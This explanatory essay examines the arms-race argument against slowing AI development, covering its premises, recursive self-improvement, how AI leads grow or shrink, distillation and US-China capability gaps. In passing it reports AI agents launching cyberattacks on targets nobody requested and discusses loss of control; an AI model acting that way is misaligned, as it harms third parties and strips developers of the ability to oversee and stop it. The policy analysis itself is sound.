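# The arms-race argument against slowing AI development

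## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The arms-race argument against slowing AI development is that a country or company that slows down alone only hands control of the future to a rival. The full version starts from the claim that sufficiently capable AI will do all later inventing, so whoever leads in AI will end up with the best weapons, medicines, chips and everything else. People mostly make the argument about the United States and China, but the reasoning is the same when one AI company worries about another.

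American politicians regularly invoked the race with China well before anyone in power was discussing a slowdown. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) described members of Congress using it to argue for more coal production and for waiving environmental rules on mineral refineries. In September 2026 the argument became the main reply to a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who published an essay on September 12 asking the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* that those three companies build most of the models the United States is using to race China.

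The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. A *lead* is how far one developer or country is ahead at the frontier, measured in either months or capability. In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American lead over China at three to six months (The Star, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, 2026). Writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) cited a Stanford report that found a 2.7 percent performance gap between the two countries' best models (*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). It is hard to convert one figure into the other.

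*Restraint* means developing AI more slowly than one could, with a complete pause as the extreme case. Restraint is *unilateral* when one party holds back regardless of what its rivals do, and *conditional* when it lasts only as long as the rivals hold back too. *Pacing* refers to the 2026 proposals to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

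Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world. As of December 2026, they can carry out long computer tasks on their own, singly or in large groups, and they are overtaking people in one field after another. Progress has sped up sharply since about the summer, mostly because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do more of the next round.

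### The five premises

Politicians tend to give the argument in a sentence. Written out, it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will do all later inventing, so people will need to invent nothing more. (This is the *last-invention claim*, which goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good.)
2. A lead in AI lasts, or grows.
3. A lead in AI brings control of other technologies, and through them power over rivals.
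4. The leader holds that control, and the AI does not.
5. Rivals will not slow down if one side does.

Conclusion: restraint by one side cannot work.

Each premise rules out a way that slowing down might turn out all right. If the first is false, a country that fell behind in AI could still make its own discoveries. If the second is false, it could fall behind for a year and catch up. The third is needed because knowing how to build something is different from having it. A leader with a brilliant reactor design still has to find the steel, the workers and the site. If the fourth is false, the winner gains nothing, because the race ends in *loss of control*, meaning that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways the developers cannot stop. If the fifth is false, the rivals of a side that slows down may soon do the same.

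### Three strengths of the claim

"Winning" the race can mean at least three different things, and speakers slide between them.

The most extreme is total control of later discovery, in which the leader's AI makes every important invention from then on, and rivals make none or make them too late to matter. This requires the first four premises to hold in their strongest form.

The next possibility is a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination. It relies less on premise 1, because a leader might gain this advantage with a handful of military technologies, such as a reliable way to disable an opponent's nuclear forces, even if others kept making advances in fields like batteries. But it relies heavily on premise 3, since the leader would have to build and use those technologies against an opponent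 who may anticipate them.

The weakest is an ordinary competitive edge, meaning better products, some better weapons and a stronger negotiating position for as long as the lead lasts. Great powers have gained and lost such edges many times. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States is in two AI races with China at once, and described the familiar one as a contest for an "economic, military, and geopolitical edge".

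An ordinary edge is the easiest of the three to believe in, and the conclusion needs more than that. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a country slows down alone. Let *r* be the amount by which this lowers the probability of a catastrophe such as loss of control, and *D* the harm that catastrophe would do. Let *q* be the probability that slowing down hands the lead to a rival, and *L* the harm if it does. Leaving other costs and benefits aside, slowing down is worth it when

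*r* × *D* > *q* × *L*

If the country stands to lose only an ordinary advantage, *L* is small compared with *D*. If *L* is a hundredth of *D*, for example, and the lead is certain to pass to the rival (*q* = 1), slowing down is worthwhile when it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Governments regularly accept similar trades when they make drug companies or aircraft makers wait for approval.

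Suppose the rival's victory would be as bad as the catastrophe, so that *L* equals *D*. If the lead is certain to pass to the rival, no slowdown can be worth it, because *r* cannot be greater than 1. If *q* is one half, the slowdown has to cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 50 percentage points, which is possible only if that probability started above 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on *L* being enormous and *q* being close to 1. A country with a six-month lead that loses three months to caution still has a lead, so *q* depends on how long the slowdown is.

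There is one way to get from an ordinary edge to the conclusion, which is to claim that *r* is zero. If the rival will build the same dangerous systems anyway, slowing down adds no safety, so any loss at all is reason enough not to do it. Many people seem to have this in mind when they call unilateral restraint pointless. But *r* is zero only if the slower side's own systems would have added nothing to the danger and its slowing down has no effect on the rival's speed. Bessent himself has given a reason to doubt the second condition. He told Congress that Chinese firms distill from closed American models, as Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a follower that relies on it has less to copy when the leader slows down.

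### What Trump, Johnson and Bessent said

President Donald Trump supplied the argument's slogan. On September 13, he told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins", Stanciuc reported. The next day he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on Truth Social and argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown, according to *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026). The slogan doesn't specify what the winner wins, so it fits all three strengths of the claim equally well.

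Trump's other posts that day supplied some of the premises. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This assumes premise 4, since a president can be a guardrail only if the AI does what people tell it to. He also claimed that President Xi Jinping had declared that China would put no obstacles in AI's path, which is premise 5. Stan (2026), in *'I am the Hoax Buster'*, noted that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. In the same post, Trump called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax. Someone who believes that doesn't need the stronger claims, because if there is no catastrophe to avoid, slowing down has no benefit to weigh against even a modest loss.

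Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made the case in more ordinary terms. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said on CNN on September 13 (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). On NBC the same day, he called losing the American edge "a national security threat" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). In these remarks he warned of losing an advantage but made no claim about world domination. He had come closer to premise 2 in March, when he told a technology forum that the window for American leadership in AI "will not stay open indefinitely" (press release from Speaker Johnson's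 office, 2026). That suggests the race will end at some point, after which the countries' positions will be fixed.

Yet Johnson had no objection to the companies slowing down voluntarily. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said in the same remarks to Reuters. Judging by the headline of KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026), Bessent took a similar view. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, because the four biggest AI labs had just endorsed slowing down, as Phifer reported, and if all four did so, the effect on the race with China would be much the same as that of a law. Johnson and Bessent may have meant that one company could stop while its American competitors carried on, so that the country kept its lead. Johnson also seems to object to Congress doing the slowing. He told CNN that Congress knew less about the frontier than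 the companies did, and that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be.

Bessent made the strongest version of the claim. If China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", he said at an event on September 8, and "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). No ordinary lead could make everything else irrelevant, so he must mean a decisive strategic advantage or control of all later discovery. His claim also depends on China pulling ahead. By his April estimate of a three-to-six-month US lead, a half-year slowdown might let China draw level. For China then to pull away, premise 2 must also be true, and leads in AI must grow.

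In June, at the Economic Club of New York, he had offered a milder reason for staying ahead. The Chinese are willing to discuss AI, he said, because "we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", as quoted in a release from Senator Banks's office (2026). This treats the lead as leverage for an agreement, a purpose that someone who wanted conditional restraint could accept. The talks have so far produced something more limited. In November Bessent described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods of testing models and tell each other about serious incidents. It included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

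Commentators have been more explicit about what winning would mean. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win: reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, and owning the freely downloadable model that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks China is already ahead in the second, as users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy argues that the United States would lose both contests if it slowed down. But losing the second would matter much less, because popularity with the world's software developers is an ordinary advantage that a country can lose and win back.

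The suspicion in premise 5 also exists in China. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that American companies were calling for a slowdown because Chinese models were catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. A Chinese official who believes this has the same reason not to slow down as an American official who believes what Trump says about Xi.

### Accepting part of the argument and slowing down anyway

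Amodei concedes much of the arms-race argument but still supports slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That implies that it matters a great deal who builds AI first, and that some rivals would carry on regardless. In the same paragraph he wrote that the industry has to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

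The two views are compatible if one of the other premises is weaker than it looks, and Amodei most clearly doubts premise 4. One of his two reasons for wanting to slow down is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned with its developers' intentions could have done catastrophic damage. In terms of the calculation above, he believes *r* × *D* is large. His other reason is recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems they are building.

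Amodei also thinks that *q* can be kept small. In September he argued that if companies in democratic countries pace themselves together, they can gain time for safety work without giving up the American lead, provided the United States also keeps its export controls on advanced chips. From Beijing's point of view, that would still be restraint by one side only. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but Bessent estimated the lead at three to six months. A delay that long would use up the lead unless the controls widen it or China slows down too. Amodei seems well aware of this. According to Qi, who cites a Reuters report, he told CBS News on September 13 that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

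## Would AI be the last invention people need to make?

The last-invention claim comes from I. J. Good, chief statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
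2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's sentence continues with a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often drop this condition, as Gizmodo did, replacing it with an ellipsis. The claim fails without it, because if the machine is not docile, people still have to invent a way to control something cleverer than they are. Anyone who uses Good's claim as a reason to race therefore also relies on premise 4, that the leader holds the power and the AI does not. Good still wanted the machine built soon, and wrote that the survival of humanity "depends on the early construction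 of an ultra-intelligent machine".

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, since they follow almost entirely from the definition. Step 3 is easier to dispute. A machine could design a slightly better successor, which then takes twice as long to find an improvement half as big. That would satisfy steps 1 and 2 without leading to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

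Step 4 doesn't depend on step 3. A machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity could take over the intellectual side of inventing even if it never improved further. But Good's definition covers only thinking, and much of inventing consists of building things to find out whether they work.

### Needed, made, and all at once

Good's claim that AI is the last invention people *need* to make implies that people could stop inventing and new inventions would keep coming. People might still keep inventing, because the AI might be expensive, in use for other work, or owned by somebody else. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish research that AI could do as well as people at the same cost from research that AI actually does, since slow adoption or regulation may keep people in the job. A country that cannot get access to the best AI has an even stronger reason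 to keep its scientists at work.

Neither claim implies any particular speed of invention, but the arms-race argument depends on speed. If AI took over all inventing and new technologies arrived at twice the old pace, Good would be right, and a country six months behind would be missing about a year's worth of inventions by the old standard. That would be a nuisance, and possibly a serious one in a war. If AI instead produced a century's worth of inventions in those six months, the country would face an opponent whose technology was a hundred years ahead. Only something like this second case, in which nearly all the inventions come at once, supports the idea that the leader will control everything that comes later.

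### When research speeds itself up

Economists have a standard model for how fast invention goes, which Cunningham and colleagues take from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of technology and *R* the amount of research effort. Then

rate of progress = *c* × *A*^φ × *R*^λ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If it is positive, they help, as a better microscope helps a biologist. If it is negative, the easy discoveries have gone and the remaining ones are harder. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers add. It is usually below 1, because two teams may spend a year on the same idea.

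If the number of researchers stays fixed, percentage growth slows whenever φ is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. These industries have kept up steady growth only by putting more and more effort into research.

AI could change this by supplying the research effort itself. If AI does all the research and *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the rate of progress becomes proportional to *A* raised to the power φ + λ. The outcome then depends on whether that sum is above, at or below 1. The table shows what happens when φ is 0.75, 0.25 or −0.25, assuming that λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

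| φ + λ | Months taken by each of the first four doublings | Time until technology is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 70 percent as long as the one before, so *A* would mathematically reach infinity after 3.4 years, though in practice something would run out first. In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing but never stops. The last-invention claim is equally true in all three rows, because AI does all the inventing in each, but a rival one year behind is in a very different position in the top row than in the bottom one.

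Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of which row AI research falls in, looking only at software. Here *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. They hold computing power fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. More efficient software doesn't turn into research effort one for one, so their version of the test multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself only if the product is above 1.

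The first number is the return to research, λ/(1 − φ). Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and the computing power used for experiments, which makes this about 1. On its own, that would put AI research in the middle row of the table. The second number is the effect of efficiency on capabilities, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They put it at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about four and a half points. The third number is how much each extra point raises research productivity. It has to be at least 15 percent for the product of the three numbers to pass 1. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added around 9 percent since coding agents arrived, so the product is about 0.6.

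That 9 percent is below the 15 percent threshold, but the estimate is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process has been growing tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper also treats the 9 percent as rising. Two of the researchers, in a note for the evaluation group METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

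Burtsev (2026) describes a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* and adds that when organisations share improvements, the research field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. This complicates worries about who comes first, because such an explosion would depend on rivals learning from one another, and a leader that cut itself off might lose it.

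### What a bottleneck does to the total

Suppose a project takes ten months. AI can speed up eight of them, but the other two are spent on a test that can't be shortened. If AI does its part ten times faster, the eight months become 0.8 and the project takes 2.8 months, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the project takes 2.08 months. It can never take less than two months, so the whole project can go at most five times faster, however capable the AI is. In general, if a fraction *b* of the work can't be sped up, the maximum overall speedup is 1/*b*.

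The part that AI doesn't speed up also takes a growing share of the project's time. In the example, the test goes from a fifth of the time to more than 70 percent once AI does the rest ten times faster. OpenAI expects the same in its own work, writing in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

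Cells in a laboratory take days to grow, however well the experiment is designed. Clinical trials take even longer. If a drug needs four years of research and six years of trials, an AI that did the research overnight would cut the total from ten years to six, making development about 1.7 times as fast. Part of a trial consists of waiting to see whether patients are still well after two years, and greater intelligence can't shorten that wait. Similarly, a company has to build and run a production line to find out whether a new way of making chips works at scale.

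But this arithmetic limits only the speed of a single project, and many projects can run at once. A country with enough laboratories and patients could run a hundred trials at the same time. Better thinking can also reduce the number of tests needed. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, it takes ten trials on average to get one success, and an AI that doubled that success rate would cut the average to five. In some fields simulation may replace part of the testing, though its reliability depends on the experiments people have used to check it. None of this would reduce the six years to days.

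AI research is limited mostly by computing power because it depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, with the other 90 percent going into experiments. A million AI researchers might not get very far without chips to run experiments on, though how far is an open question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labs can make up for scarce computing power with more thinking, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The results from their two versions of the model diverged.

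Software progress also has bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that this will cause "growth spurts". If training needs two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the other soon accounts for almost all of the total cost. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

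### How much research AI was doing in 2026

The best evidence on this question comes from the AI companies, which are automating their own research first. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave figures for the tasks that its researchers hand to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

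These are big changes for seven months, but the percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and people don't usually delegate work they expect to go badly. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied a lot by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. When success is this uneven, the tasks that agents fail at become bottlenecks that limit how much agents can speed up research overall.

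Choosing what to work on may be another part of research that AI doesn't take over. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up very little of what agents produced, and that people still set the priorities. By November this was less clear. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

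Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, The Rundown AI reported. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude itself gave some of the ratings behind the figure. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and hadn't helped with the rest, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast.

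An outside estimate of the actual speed-up is higher. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* reports that they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help (Lorica, 2026). They saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

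The 1.9 is approximate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses at the top that Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence from the published version. But even the low figures mean that AI research is going faster than it did. A doubling is far short of a century of progress in six months, but it isn't reassuring, because a self-sustaining acceleration would start gradually. In the table above, the second doubling takes only three and a half months less than the first.

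The autumn's most striking result, a faster fall in *pretraining loss*, is harder to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training and before the later ones. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of it for models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

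That looks like the top row of the table, but a sudden bend can have other causes. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that the bend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, most of the drop comes from ordinary human work whose results arrived late and all at once, together with computing power that was already available. The loss data alone can't settle the matter, because they measure how good the models were and not who had the ideas.

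Loss also measures only part of a model's capability, because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So even if loss improves seven times faster, models may not improve seven times faster at the tasks people use them for.

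### Field by field

Good's claim is closest to being true in mathematics, where researchers need no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof in full. AI agents have already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the subject. Researchers also find mistakes quickly, whereas a drug company may need years to find out that it was wrong. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as The Rundown AI noted. In mathematics, and in the parts of computer science and cryptography that resemble it, a leader's AI could plausibly make most of the important discoveries before anyone else.

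Software is nearly as favourable, at least where a program can test whether the result works. AI research is harder because, although ideas may be easy to generate, testing them uses scarce chips. Whether AI can accelerate its own research is the most important unknown in this section, and the numbers so far are too close to the threshold for a confident answer either way. Even if it can, the acceleration might stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that matter to the economy, and show that the first can take off without the second.

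In chemistry, biology and materials science, AI can propose far more than anyone can test, so the pace depends on laboratories as well as on models. If one in ten AI-designed proteins binds to its target, a laboratory has to make and test about ten to find one that does, and binding is only an early step towards a drug. A better model would raise that rate, but it would also produce more ideas to test. Robots could run some laboratories around the clock, but someone has to build them. In medicine, energy and most weapons development, much of the time goes into trials, prototypes and construction. AI may well do all the thinking in these fields one day, and people would then no longer need to invent anything, as Good expected, but the inventions would still take years to arrive. If a treatment takes six years to test, a rival whose AI proposes the same treatment six months later can start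 its own trial while the leader's still has five and a half years to run.

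## Does a lead in AI grow or shrink?

Under premise 2, a lead in AI lasts or grows. Whether that is true can depend on whether the lead is in months or in capability. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level six months late. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower at any given moment. If capability doubles every month, six doublings fit into the same six months and the leader is 64 times as capable. For a lag of *L* months and a doubling time of *T* months,

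capability ratio = 2^(*L*/*T*)

The gap in capability can widen even if the follower never falls further behind in time. If recursive self-improvement speeds up everyone's progress equally, a country that stays six months behind can go from having slightly worse AI to having far worse AI. This is probably the best reason to take premise 2 seriously.

### Adding catch-up

Followers do their own research, but they also benefit from *spillover*, which is progress they gain from the leader's work through publication, copying, hiring, theft or distillation. A simple model keeps the two apart. Measure the gap in doublings, so that a leader who is four times as capable is two doublings ahead. Let *d* be the number of doublings per year by which the leader's own research outpaces the follower's own research. Let κ (kappa) be the share of the existing gap that spillover closes each year. The gap then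 grows by *d* each year and shrinks by κ times its current size, and it stops changing when the two are equal:

gap = *d*/κ

For example, suppose the leader's research doubles its capability twice a year, the follower's doubles its capability once, and spillover closes half the gap each year. Then *d* is 1 and κ is 0.5. If the two start level, the gap is one doubling after a year, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and it approaches two doublings. At that limit, the leader is four times as capable as the follower. Because the leader's capability doubles twice a year, the follower is 12 months behind.

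The table shows how that changes if AI speeds up research or the leader becomes more secretive.

| Case | Leader's own doublings per year | Follower's own doublings per year | κ | Gap settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months |
| Both speed up | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 times | 12 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 64 times | 18 months |
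| Only the leader speeds up, and it shares less | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4,096 times | 36 months |

Recursive self-improvement would probably raise *d*, because the leader's researchers have better AI to help them. Secrecy would lower κ. A leader that keeps its best model for its own research raises *d* and lowers κ at the same time, which could turn a modest lead into an enormous one.

Even so, the gap stops growing in every row. It grows without limit only if κ falls to zero or *d* keeps rising, as it would if AI research accelerated itself in the way the previous section described. The gap also takes years to settle, so if most of the acceleration happened within a single year, spillover would have little time to limit the gap and the formula would be a poor guide.

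Spillover alone also can't move a follower ahead of the leader. If the leader in the example slowed to the follower's own pace, the gap would halve every year but never reverse. For China to "pull away", as Bessent fears, its own research would have to advance faster than American research. This doesn't establish how long a leader could safely slow down.

### How progress reaches followers

Publication is the most open channel, and it spreads knowledge in both directions. China received 20.6 percent of AI citations in 2024 and the United States 12.6 percent, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Stanford's AI Index. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, transfer even more, because the follower gets a finished product instead of a description. The best of them in mid-2026 were Chinese, so this channel helped American companies too. It may be narrowing,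 however. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese labs have begun withholding their best models.

People carry knowledge when they change jobs. The United States gains less from this than it used to, because migration of AI talent to the country has collapsed, according to The Next Web (2026). Theft is harder to fit into the model, because κ describes a steady leak, whereas a thief who copied a leading AI model's parameters would close most of the gap in a day. Followers also discover things independently, which is easier once somebody has shown that an approach works.

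The most disputed channel is distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk. In a looser form, the stronger model only grades the weaker one's answers.

According to Anthropic, by May 2026 the White House had published a memo on distillation and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to address it. The company wants Congress to state explicitly that this kind of distillation is illegal.

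Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. Anthropic thinks a lot of it does, and cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as the "back door" the labs depend on. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own training data.

The public evidence is weak. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) looked for a moment when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On a popular index from the company Artificial Analysis, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. But scaling01 considers this a weak way to date the distillation and lists other explanations, including that Chinese labs train for the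 kinds of tests in the index and that catching up is easier than leading.

Moonshot's model Kimi K3, released in July, did well at web design and badly at hacking. The Decoder suggests that this supports US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. But a lab that had put its own effort into web design and neglected hacking would have got the same results.

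How much China relies on distillation to keep up matters a great deal for the arms-race argument. If distillation is the main reason, the United States could widen its lead by cutting off China's access to American models, and an American slowdown would also slow China. If distillation is one factor among several, both effects would be smaller.

### What holds followers back

American companies have far more money than Chinese ones. The Next Web reported that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China. These figures leave out state funding, which is substantial in China. American companies also have far more chips, partly because the US government restricts sales of the best ones to China. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, said in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to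 American AI Leadership*, that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies make perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

Followers also can't copy a model they can't use. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Selected partners got it on April 7, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, in June. So for three and a half months, Anthropic could use a model for its own research that a Chinese lab could not openly buy access to. Comparisons of released models leave out this part of the lead.

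### Measuring the gap

The more careful measurements treat AI models like students taking an exam. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on θ − δ. It estimates both values from which models solved which tasks. It then finds when American models first reached the ability that a Chinese model has now.

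The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a similar method, and scaling01 used it to make a preliminary estimate for Kimi K3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with the closed models that performed about as well. CAISI returned to the subject in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which matches that Chinese model with an American one released six months earlier.

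| Source and date | Chinese models | Measure | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data from 2023 to 2025 | Best at each time | ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in four fields | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
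| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

There's no clear sign that the lag in months is growing or shrinking. All the 2026 estimates fall inside the range Epoch AI found for earlier years. AISI did see the gap in hacking narrow from the six to ten months it had been through most of 2025. CAISI's chart in May showed the overall gap widening, but The Decoder pointed out that Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding roughly steady.

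A few months' lag can still mean a large gap in capability. In CAISI's May evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

Estimates of the lead depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. But DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind, as the American think tank CFR noted. CAISI's estimate was eight months, partly because it used some private tests, which developers can't train for. On a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, while on a well-known public set of science questions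 they scored 90 and 96 percent. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, but CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results.

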